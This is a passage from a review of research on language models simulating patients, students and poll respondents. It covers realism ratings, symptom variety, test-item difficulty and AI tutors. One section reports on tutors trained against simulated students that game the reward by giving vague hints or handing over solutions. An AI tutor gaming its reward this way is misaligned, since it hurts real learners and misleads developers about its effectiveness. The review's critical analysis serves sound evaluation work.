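These designs target oversharing and too little diversity, which *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names as the most common problems with simulated patients. But a developer can also make simulated patients too difficult. If half of them refuse to go to hospital and only one real patient in fifty does, the test will again give the wrong success rate. *Think Like a Doctor* and *VeriSim* both report that human evaluators found their simulated patients realistic. A comparison like Bean's would still be needed to show that the simulators can predict how people will do with a chatbot.

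Developers can also test a chatbot on real patients under supervision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital, funded by Google's parent company, in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or add something in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better with the chatbot than without it.

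### Finding faults without measuring how common they are

Simulated patients are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large as chatbots that answer questions about preparing for a colonoscopy. Each model played both patient and adviser in 250 conversations. Every model gave some harmful advice, usually because it left out or misread part of the hospital's instructions. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient to eat something the instructions forbid, its developers need to fix that fault, whether or not a real patient has asked the same question.

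The proportion of wrong answers is less informative, because it depends on which questions patients ask. Kaumenova and colleagues made the simulated questions more varied by generating ten at each turn and choosing one at random, but still call for tests with real patients' questions.

Even real patients' questions would not reveal every problem. Kaumenova and colleagues describe patients who arrive at the hospital with the second half of their laxative drink because they think they should take it there. These patients have no reason to ask where to drink it, so a developer who wants a chatbot to prevent the mistake has to learn about it from the clinic.

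### Judging patient materials

Some simulated patients have to misunderstand information the way real patients would. *DischargeBench* (2026), for example, tests chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients with different levels of health literacy, using 320 cases based on hospital records. This assumes that a model playing a patient with low health literacy will be confused by the same things as a real patient.

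In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers about hospital discharge summaries with those of simulated patients. They chose four summaries from American hospital records, one for each combination of short or long and simple or difficult. Each of 99 people recruited online read three of them. For each summary, participants answered eight questions about facts, such as whether they knew their diagnosis, and two about how clear or difficult the summary seemed. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions while playing personas that differed in education, gender, age, ethnicity and how often they used healthcare.

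The researchers put the answer options in order and counted how many steps separated the personas' most common answer from people's. When they grouped people by education, the models were off by 0.59 to 0.91 steps on factual questions and by 0.75 to 1.63 on perception questions. Two random halves of the same human group differed by 0.36 to 0.65 steps.

The difference in the models' accuracy between facts and perceptions is smaller than these figures suggest, because the perception questions had longer scales. The largest possible error was 4 steps for perception questions and an average of about 2.9 steps for factual ones. The average error was about 31% of the maximum for perceptions and 26% for facts.

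On factual questions, all four models came closer to the most common answers of people with a college degree than to those of people without one, but only by 0.03 to 0.19 steps. When the researchers compared all the answers instead of just the most common one, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came slightly closer to people without a degree. So the study gives only weak evidence that models simulate educated readers better than less educated ones on factual questions.

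Sonnet's errors on perceptions were larger and would matter more to a hospital. Its less educated personas tended to find the summaries unclear, but the most common answer among less educated people was "very clear" for three of the four summaries. On three summaries, Sonnet almost always answered that a reader could find facts such as the diagnosis, while 54–87% of people said the information was missing or they didn't know. A hospital relying on these personas would try to reassure readers who already felt confident, and would leave out facts that those readers could not find.

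All four models chose "I don't know" and "not provided" too rarely. Ma and colleagues think this was partly because the prompt allowed only a letter as an answer, which left no room to express doubt. But people had to choose from the same list, which included both options. Asking for an explanation first brought Sonnet's factual answers on one summary much closer to people's but barely changed GPT-5.2's. On the perception questions about another summary, neither model ever chose the two options that made up 23% of people's answers.

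The largest disagreement between Sonnet and people in the study may only reflect how the researchers counted answers. When asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, Sonnet always chose "all of the above", while people's choices split almost equally among fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. People could tick several boxes, and the researchers counted each tick separately, so the result would have looked almost the same if everybody had ticked all three symptoms.

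The sample was also small and young for a study of hospital patients. Of the 99 participants, 82 were under 45 and only one was 65 or older, whereas a third of the personas were 65. The participants only imagined a hospital stay, and the study used only one summary of each type. Ma and colleagues recommend checking patient materials with personas first, then with people from the intended audience.

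### Reporting symptoms

Patients with the same questionnaire score can have very different symptoms. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, rates how often somebody has had each of nine symptoms, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). One patient could score 18 by having all nine symptoms at level 2, and another by having six at level 3 and none of the others. They may need different help, for instance if only one of them has trouble sleeping.

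*The Average Patient* (2026) therefore compares simulated patients only with real people who have the same total. Its measure of variety is the average difference between two respondents, added up over the questions:

$$D = \text{average of } \sum_{k=1}^{9} |x_k - x'_k|$$

where *x*ₖ and *x*′ₖ are the two respondents' answers to question *k*. If one person has only the first six symptoms at level 3 and another has only the last six, they differ by 3 points on six questions, so the difference is 18. Two people who answer 2 throughout differ by 0.

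The study used 17 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.5. Most prompts gave only a one-line persona naming a severity, such as moderate depression. Across questionnaires on depression, anxiety and other conditions, simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of people with the same total scores. Among those scoring 15 to 24 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, nearly every simulated patient had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with roughly half of the people in the comparison survey of 41,714 Americans.

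The personas also scored as more ill than they were meant to be. Those described as mildly depressed had a median total score of 12, although the mild range is 5 to 9. The models may have treated "mildly depressed" as a diagnosis, which usually requires at least 10 points.

People pretending to be ill answered more like patients than the models did. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students were offered a discount on their fees to answer questions about post-traumatic symptoms as if they were injured. They chose "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student chose it at most 37% as often. The human groups were small, but every model differed significantly from the students who were pretending.

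More detailed prompts helped only partly. Seven of the models also received five real people's answer sheets as examples, which raised the variety of their PHQ-9 answers to between 31% and 57% of the human level. Two published sets of personas, one of which clinicians had checked, reached between 32% and 50%. Giving the model a real person's symptoms and asking it only to put them into words in an interview helped more, restoring half to two thirds of the variety. However, this method requires data from patients, or at least a statistical model fitted to such data.

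Too little variety in symptoms also undermines chatbot tests. A chatbot that interviewed patients but recorded every symptom as present, whatever they said, would be right about 81% of the time if the patients were based on real symptom profiles. The interviewer tested in *The Average Patient* was right 96–98% of the time with such patients. With patients described only by severity, both would look almost perfect, because hardly any of those patients lacked a symptom.

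### Health attitudes and treatment preferences

When a persona's prompt states its attitudes, they are harder to check than symptoms. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), GPT-4o mini plays people who believe health misinformation, so that researchers can test ways to correct it. Human raters judged whether each simulated user showed the health literacy and strength of belief in its profile. A persona can pass this check as a committed vaccine sceptic and still change its mind after two good arguments, when a real sceptic would not. This is a concern because the simulations in the Hewitt and Park studies exaggerated how much experimental treatments changed people's answers.

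Errors in simulated patients' treatment preferences could affect which treatments a health service pays for. Health economists sometimes ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a condition such as severe arthritis. Someone who answers seven values life with severe arthritis at 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1.

Suppose a treatment costs £6,000 and removes a patient's arthritis for a year. If the public, on average, values a year with arthritis at 0.7 of a year in full health, the treatment adds the equivalent of 0.3 years in full health, at £20,000 per year gained. If a synthetic sample's average is 0.8, the same treatment adds only 0.2 years, at £30,000 per year gained. The error of 0.1 raises the estimated cost per year gained by 50%, which could be enough for a health service to reject the treatment.

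Accurate symptom reports would not show that personas can make trade-offs between length and quality of life. Park's personas predicted people's choices in economic games no better than the sample average did. Those games involved money rather than health, but the result gives little reason to trust personas with such trade-offs.

### Simulated therapy clients

Simulated therapy clients help train counsellors and test therapy chatbots. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated clients with depression to real people in similar conversations. The simulated clients ran on GPT-4.1 mini, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, and four Llama and Qwen models, each with two published methods for building clients.

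The simulated clients wrote longer messages than people did and became positive sooner. People averaged 18 words per message, while simulated clients averaged between 64 and 319. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of people's messages described a problem without much reflection. Simulated clients began to move past this stage by about the third turn and were noticeably more positive by the fourth. Larger models were not reliably better, and gpt-oss 20B resembled people more closely than gpt-oss 120B did with both methods.

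The comparison used actors and paid volunteers instead of therapy clients, because privacy rules make real sessions hard to obtain. The simulated clients also talked to a simulated counsellor, which may have hurried them. Hoang and colleagues got consistent results with a different model as counsellor, but they did not pair the simulated clients with human counsellors.

Simulated clients who improve this quickly would make almost any therapy chatbot look effective. Unrealistic clients can still give students useful practice, however. *The Average Patient* cites a randomized study by Louie and others in which practice with simulated clients improved the measured skills of more than ninety novice counsellors. But a student who has practised only with articulate, cooperative clients may be unprepared for one who keeps answering "I don't know".

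### Why realism ratings are not enough

Developers often ask clinicians to rate how realistic a simulated patient seems. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT 4.5, ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 40 plastic surgery consultations. Three clinically trained raters gave every model an average realism score above 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini averaged 5. But ten of the 40 patients were called Maria, none was over 65, and all were women, even though the operations included hand surgery and liposuction, which men also have.

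Each of those patients could exist, and a rater who reads one conversation at a time judges only whether that patient could. The same is true of behaviour: some real patients list every symptom in their first message, so a clinician may reasonably call such a message realistic. The chatbot test goes wrong because nearly all the simulated patients write that way. A rater who sees only the conversation also can't tell what the patient has left out.

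Clinicians' experience may not cover this situation either. Doctors know how patients talk in a consulting room, where the doctor asks the questions, but they rarely see how people decide at home whether to seek help, as Bean's participants were doing.

People's inability to tell simulated speech from real speech is also only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. Cong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of large language models*, had GPT-4o mini imitate people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. About half the raters couldn't reliably distinguish its sentences from real ones, but the raters disagreed with each other, and the researchers suspect that the short written extracts were hard to judge. Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026), in *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, similarly argue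 that fluent and plausible language in clinical questionnaires does not make a measurement valid.

Comparing simulated patients with human conversations is a stronger check, but its value depends on who the humans are. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses actors who play patients for medical students, which it acknowledges is an imperfect standard. A simulator could match them closely by learning how actors perform. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) uses real patients' words instead. Even the best model it tested, Qwen2.5 72B, had low similarity scores, but those scores partly measure shared wording, and two real patients might not score highly against each other. The study also found that the simulated patients were too polite, organized and medically coherent, which is harder to attribute to the scoring method.

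Expert judgement is more informative when experts compare two simulated patients. Hoang and colleagues showed 20 mental health professionals pairs of conversations based on the same client and asked which was more like a real one. The majority choice matched the measured similarity to human conversations in 92% of cases. However, the researchers used only pairs that were far apart in their ranking, and individual professionals often disagreed. Such comparisons can help a developer pick the better of two simulators, but the better one may still be too unlike real clients to test a chatbot.

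## Simulated students in education research

A language model that plays a student can usually answer the questions correctly, so it has to imitate a learner's mistakes. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one answers 26 to 52 − 38 and 35 to 71 − 46, but gets 58 − 32 right. A teacher who sees all three answers can work out the misunderstanding. A model told to make mistakes might answer 15, 24 and 27. Each answer is a believable slip, but together they don't reveal a misunderstanding that a teacher could correct.

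Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes its answers even when it plays a novice. They call this the competence paradox. They want a simulated student to apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, make only mistakes that its stated gaps in knowledge explain, and otherwise perform at the student's level.

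Older simulated students avoided the paradox because they knew only the rules that programmers had written or that the program had learned from worked examples. But somebody had to anticipate the errors one by one, and researchers often didn't compare the results with real students. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review in which almost half of the studies from 2010 to 2019 included no formal validation. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing knowledge from a language model and then teaching it back. Most researchers instead use prompts or fine-tune a model on real students' answers.

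A simulated student who is supposed to learn also has to improve at a learner's pace. People's error rates usually fall quickly at first and then more slowly, a pattern called the power law of practice, which *CogEvolution* (2026) uses to judge simulated students. In its simplest form,

$$E(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *E*(*n*) is the error rate on the *n*th attempt, *A* is the error rate on the first attempt and *α* sets how fast errors fall. A student who starts with a 60% error rate and has an *α* of 0.5 still makes errors 30% of the time on the fourth attempt and 20% on the ninth. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), students needed a median of about seven practice opportunities to reach 80% mastery of a skill. They differed far more in what they knew at the start than in how fast they improved. A simulated student who masters every skill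 after one hint is therefore hard to believe.

Researchers use simulated students for three purposes, and each requires a different kind of accuracy. To estimate how hard a test question is, simulated students only need to get it wrong as often as real students do. To test or train an AI tutor, they also need to make the same mistakes as real students and respond believably to teaching. To answer surveys about school life, they need to reflect attitudes and experiences that no test measures.

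### How hard a test question is

Test makers normally try out new questions on students before counting them towards anyone's score, which can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. They then estimate each question's difficulty with item response theory, a family of statistical models that put students and questions on the same scale. In the simplest model, the probability that a student answers correctly depends only on the student's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

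$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A student of ability −1 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.

Suppose a persona meant to have an ability of −1 gets this question right 90% of the time. The formula then gives the question a difficulty of about −3.2. A test maker who believed that figure might give the question to students of ability −3.2 and expect half of them to answer correctly, when only about 4% would.

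In practice, test makers don't know anyone's ability beforehand, so they estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. If every simulated student is too able by the same amount, this method can still rank the questions correctly by difficulty. But if every simulated student answers everything correctly, the answers can't show which questions are harder. This is a real risk with strong general-purpose models, which performed at the level of the 95th to 99th percentile of American students in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025), according to a later summary.

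*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether role-play can lower that level. The researchers used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests nationally representative samples of American students and publishes how many answer each question correctly. Ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families role-played classes of up to 300 students in grades 4, 8 and 12. The prompts described what students can do at each of the assessment's four achievement levels, from Below Basic to Advanced. The researchers compared the share of simulated students who got each question right with the real share.

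The best single model, Gemma 2 27B, reached a correlation of 0.78 in grade 12. Averaging three Gemma models gave 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. The researchers picked those three because they had done best on the same questions, which slightly inflates the result. Averaging all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74.

Asking a model directly what percentage of students would answer correctly was nearly useless, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14, and GPT-4o did no better. This failure suggests that the models had not memorized the published success rates, even though the questions are public. In Doudkin's study of survey panels, however, direct estimates beat the personas, so neither method is always better.

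Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker maths often simulate students better. Some of their results fit that conclusion and some don't:

| Model | Questions it could solve itself | Correlation with real success rates across grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | above 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.51 to 0.62 |
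| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.58 to 0.62 |

The Qwen models were better at maths than the Gemma models but worse at simulating students. Llama 3.1 8B, however, was slightly worse than Gemma 3 27B at maths and far worse at simulating students. Within the Gemma family, the stronger models simulated students at least as well as the weaker ones. The pattern may reflect how Google trained Gemma, but ten models from three developers are too few to tell.

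In classes of 50 students simulated by Gemma 2 9B, giving the students varied first names raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.72 in grade 4 and from 0.67 to 0.74 in grade 12. This is surprising because a first name doesn't indicate whether someone can do fractions. The researchers can't say whether the names just made the prompts more specific or led the model to reproduce stereotypes about race and gender. If stereotypes caused the improvement, a test maker would be getting better averages from a model that portrays some groups as worse at maths.

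The simulated students often did not make the same mistakes as real students. The most popular wrong answer was the same in the simulated and real classes about 31% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. Picking a wrong answer at random would match 33% of the time on a four-option question and 25% of the time on a five-option question, so the weakest models were close to chance. A test maker could use these simulations to guess which questions are hard, but not to choose wrong options that reveal what students misunderstand.

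Simply telling a model to answer as a weak student has almost no effect on its accuracy. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. The instruction typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and sometimes raised it. GPT-4.1 answered 89.5% of the medical questions correctly without the instruction and 90.6% with it. On 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, more than nine in ten models got the answer right.

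Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it was. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and real difficulty averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT maths. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. GPT-5's correlation rose to 0.47 when the researchers averaged its ordinary rating with ratings it gave from the viewpoints of weak, average and strong students. They attribute the gain to noise cancelling out, since any one viewpoint was as likely to lower the correlation as to raise it.

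The prompts in that study named a level of ability without describing it, because the researchers wanted to see how models would interpret the label. Acquaye's team instead described each level, and the simulated students' scores rose from one level to the next, as they should. Prompts may need to state what the student can't do.

### Telling the model what the student cannot do

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, tested this idea on 15 fraction-subtraction questions that 536 real middle-school students had answered. Experts had broken the test down into five skills, such as simplifying fractions and borrowing from a whole number. A student may or may not have mastered each skill, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. For each profile, the researchers wrote a prompt that described in plain sentences what the student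 can and cannot do.

They ran eight model configurations under three conditions. In the first, the model got no profile and predicted a typical student's answers. In the second, each simulated student got a random profile, with an even chance of having mastered each skill. In the third, the profiles followed the proportions a statistical model estimated from the 536 real students. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty for six of the configurations.

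| Model | No profile | Random profiles | Profiles in real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The random profiles are the fairer test because they need only a list of the skills. The real proportions came from the same students whose results the simulation was supposed to predict, and a test maker with a new test would not have those proportions. The random profiles accounted for most of the improvement.

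Profiles also made the simulated students more varied. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five different answer sheets for 536 simulated students, 64% of whom got everything right. With random profiles it produced 133, compared with 267 from the real students.

These results suggest that weaker models do not always make better simulated students. Gemini 3.0 Flash did much better with reasoning on than off. The Qwen models, which ran without reasoning, could not simulate the strongest students. Even with a profile that included all five skills, Qwen 3.5 27B performed at about the average human level. A capable model seems to help when the prompt specifies which skills are missing, although nobody has run the same comparison on Acquaye's questions.

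The estimated difficulties were still inaccurate. With random profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a typical error of 1.30 on the difficulty scale. An error of that size makes a question that a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly look like one with a 79% or 21% chance. This is too large an error for an adaptive test, which chooses each question to suit the student's ability. The estimates are good enough for deciding which of 200 draft questions deserve a trial with real students, and Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of use. Simulating 100 students cost between $0.03 and $14.

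Experts also agree fairly well on which skills fraction subtraction requires, and a student either borrows correctly or doesn't. It would be harder to list the skills required for essay writing or history. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier study in which groups of simulated students made up of different models reached a correlation of only 0.35 with real difficulty on questions from a database course. That study did not use skill profiles, so it doesn't show how well they would work for such a course.

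### What students say to a tutor

A simulated student in a tutoring conversation has to produce more than right or wrong answers. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with maths on Eedi, a learning platform. They gave a model each conversation up to the point where the student was about to write, had it generate the student's next message, and compared the result with the student's actual message.

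They prompted GPT-4.1 in several ways: with simple instructions, with a personality profile and with an example conversation. They also prompted GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, and told it how they would score its answers, and they fine-tuned two small Llama models on the real chats. In another test, they gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the student behaves in the conversation it was imitating. No developer would have such a summary, but the test shows how well prompting could work with perfect information.

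| | Same type of message | Same correctness | Same mistake | Change in knowledge | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 57% | 7% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1, with the summary | 51% | 68% | 19% | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Message types include answers, requests for information and off-topic remarks. "Same correctness" means that the simulated and real students were both right or both wrong. "Same mistake" applies only to turns where the real student made a mistake. For the change in knowledge, a separate model estimated how each message altered the chance that the student had mastered each skill. The score is 1 when the simulated message altered these estimates as the real one did.

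An eight-billion-parameter model trained on real chats behaved more like a student than GPT-4.1 did on nearly every measure. The prompted models' small lead on correctness is misleading because most of the students' answers were right, so a model that is nearly always right will often match them.

The prompted models also wrote longer, more polished messages than real students. When one tutor invited a student to enter an answer, the student replied "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Real students averaged about four words per message. GPT-4.1 averaged about eleven when it had an example conversation to copy, and a fine-tuned Llama averaged just over two. The fine-tuned models wrote in much the same way for every student, although some real students were chatty and others sounded helpless throughout.

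Every method scored very low on mistakes, and these scores matter most because a tutor's main job is to respond to mistakes. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths checked a sample of the conversations and got similar results. Their figures were 6% for a fine-tuned model, 4% for the simple prompt and 24% for the prompt with the summary. The highest possible score is unknown, but it is below 100% because a real student might make a different mistake on a different day. The models also had no information about each student beyond the current chat. A simulator given a term's worth of a student's homework might do much better.

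### Simulating one student at a time

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on the records of many students in a subject, then trained a separate copy for each student, using only that student's records. They simulated 30 online chess players, 15 people learning English and 15 maths students, and compared the results with GPT-5.4, which got each student's profile in its prompt.

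In chess, the trained simulators chose the same move as the player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Maia2, a model built to predict human moves at a given skill level. The gain over GPT-5.4 was much smaller in maths, where students chose among four answers. The simulators matched the student's answer 63.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 matched it 61.2% of the time, a difference of about 26 answers out of 990 (66 test questions for each of 15 students). The maths comparison also lacked a demographic baseline or a similar one, such as the most common answer among other students.

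Chess players leave behind thousands of recorded moves, far more records than maths students do. Each chess simulator had 1,000 records of its own player to learn from, compared with 153 for each maths simulator and 73 for each English simulator. A school that wanted to simulate a pupil would have an amount of data closer to the maths case than to the chess case.

Yang and colleagues also measured how the simulators respond to teaching. They gave each simulator a question that the student had got wrong, along with the student's answer and guidance from a tutor, and checked whether the simulator then gave the correct answer. The simulators answered correctly 91% of the time in chess and 92% in maths, compared with 72% and 71% for GPT-5.4.

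A higher score on this measure does not mean a more realistic student. If half of real students correct themselves after a hint, a simulator that always corrects itself would score 100%, while one that behaved like the students would score 50%. In chess and maths, the researchers could not have compared the simulators' responses with the students' own, because a language model wrote the guidance afterwards and the students never saw it. They chose the measure because a simulator that ignores guidance is no use for training a tutor. That is a fair reason to want a responsive simulator, but it does not show whether these simulators respond to the explanations that would help a person.

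StudentSim narrows the gap in imitating students' first answers by a lot in chess but very little in maths. It doesn't test whether simulated students learn as people do, and Yang and colleagues leave learning over many sessions, including forgetting, to later work.

### When the simulated student learns too easily

Developers can train an AI tutor by reinforcement learning, in which the tutor tries different replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends on a simulated student's next answer, the tutor learns whichever replies work on that simulated student.

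Suppose an AI tutor can either give a vague hint or ask a question about the student's actual mistake. Among real students, 30% solve the problem after the hint and 60% after the question. A simulated student that already knows the answer solves it 92% of the time after the hint and 95% after the question, so the question's advantage shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3. If the developer also gives the tutor a small bonus for short replies, that bonus may outweigh the remaining advantage, and the tutor will learn to give vague hints.

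Testing the finished tutor on the same simulated student would hide the damage. The tutor would appear to succeed 92% of the time but would help only 30% of real students. Simulated patients can also make a medical chatbot look better than it is, but the developer uses them only to measure the chatbot, whereas the simulated student also shapes the tutor.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways simulated students can make a tutor look better than it is. The student may only pretend to be confused, or may give an answer it isn't supposed to know. It may reveal its profile, so the tutor doesn't have to find out what the student doesn't understand. The student and the judge may be similar models, so that the judge rewards what the student already favours. The student may also learn at the wrong speed. Even if the student's knowledge were realistic,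 some problems would remain. In one experiment the paper describes, rewarding a tutor for getting simulated students to solve problems quickly made the tutor more likely to give the solution away.

A review of 88 studies of AI tutors found that 14 used simulated students. Only ten of the 88 measured learning in people, and just one of those tested whether people could still use what they had learned later or on new material. Many of the other studies did not claim to show learning, but there is still very little human evidence for checking whether a tutor that did well with simulated students also helps people learn.

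The chess experiment in *StudentSim* tried to check a tutor trained with a simulated student by having people judge its teaching, though they did not learn from it. Yang and colleagues trained one tutor by rewarding explanations that led their simulator to a better move. They trained another with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and kept a third without reinforcement learning. Eight competitive chess players then rated the explanations without knowing which tutor had written them.

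| Student used in training | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance, out of 5 | Personalization, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Training with GPT-5.4 did little to improve the quality of guidance and made the other two scores worse, as one would expect from a poor simulated student. But the reward for the tutor trained with StudentSim also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a bonus for following the intended teaching style. Those additions directly target accuracy and personalization, the two scores that improved most. The researchers reply that the additions depend on the simulator because they use its internal workings, which GPT-5.4 does not expose. Even so, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from a more realistic student. The guidance score,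 which neither addition targets so directly, was only 0.23 points higher than that of the tutor trained with GPT-5.4.

A simulated student that knows too much can also undermine exercises in which real students learn a subject by explaining it to a simulated beginner. *Simulating Novice Students* points out that the real students may stop explaining and checking, and simply accept the beginner's answers.

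### Surveys about school life

A model that answers a survey as a student has to describe school experiences it never had, but it doesn't have to perform below its ability in subjects such as fractions. *HACHIMI* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5 72B to write a million personas of students in grades 1 to 12. Each persona covers school achievement, personality and values, social relations, creativity and mental health. Automatic checks rejected contradictions, such as a stage of development that doesn't fit the student's age.

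To compare the personas with real students, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 answer questions in character from a national survey of Chinese eighth-graders and from PISA 2022, an international study of 15-year-olds. They sorted real and simulated students into 16 groups by achievement, gender and risk of poor mental health. For the Chinese survey, each group had 200 personas. The researchers then averaged the answers in each group and measured how strongly the 16 simulated averages correlated with the 16 real ones.

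Agreement varied by topic. In the Chinese survey, the correlation was at least 0.86 for how far students hoped to go in education and for what their parents expected them to achieve, but it was weak or negative for depressive symptoms, attachment to school, self-rated health and parental strictness. In PISA, the correlation was above 0.95 for confidence in maths in all five world regions studied, but it was close to zero for mental health and negative for workload.

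The high correlations are less impressive than they look. Achievement was one of the traits that defined the groups, and each persona's description included it. A model could put the groups in roughly the right order just by knowing that students who do well at maths feel more confident about it. A rule with no language model could do the same, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one. They did compare their personas with simpler ones that a model had written in one go, and theirs agreed better with real students on several questions. The correlations would also be just as high if every simulated student were one point too confident.

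The result for depressive symptoms is the most worrying. The researchers had split the real Chinese students by their scores on a depression questionnaire, so the groups must have differed sharply in their symptoms. They had split the personas by the mental health details in each description. The personas should have reproduced the difference between the student groups easily, but they did not. Perhaps the mental health details had too little influence on the personas' answers, or described something other than what the questionnaire measures.

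Jiang and colleagues suggest that a written description reveals more about schoolwork than about home life or wellbeing. They left out factual questions that nobody could answer from a description, so the personas would probably do worse on a complete survey. They advise against using the personas in place of evidence from real students on wellbeing and family life. For example, the personas' answers about workload correlated negatively with those of real students, so an education ministry that relied on the personas to decide which students needed less homework would tend to pick the wrong ones.

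## Simulated publics in policy research

In March 2026 the American think tank Heartland Forward published a poll on deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. Aaru, the company that simulated EY's wealth survey, had simulated all the respondents. Heartland Forward reported that 88% of Americans regarded these deaths as a serious problem and that 78.8% supported more federal funding to reduce them.

### How a simulated poll became news

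Heartland Forward (2026) announced the results of a simulated poll in a press release on 19 March, together with a campaign to halve the US maternal death rate in five years. It wrote of a "massive, bipartisan groundswell of support" and attributed the answers to "Americans". It explained in a note near the end that Aaru had used a "simulation-based polling methodology" to study awareness, concern and support for policies among 15 audiences, with oversamples in nine Southern states. Pollsters oversample a small group because more interviews make the estimate for that group more precise, but simulating more Southerners doesn't have that benefit.

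The accompanying summary, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), gives results to a tenth of a percentage point but leaves out the question wording, the number of personas and the model. In it, Aaru says that traditional polls use a small dataset to understand a large population, and that it expands the dataset by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". Aaru describes its data as "exceptionally accurate" and its approach as free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. The claim about fatigue is reasonable, since personas don't get tired, but the claim about bias is harder to accept, and the summary gives readers no way to test it.

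The missing wording matters because the result is described in two different ways. In the summary, 75.7% support longer coverage after childbirth under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One passage of the press release describes this as support for "Medicaid expansion", which in American politics usually means insuring more low-income adults, and someone could easily favour one policy and oppose the other.

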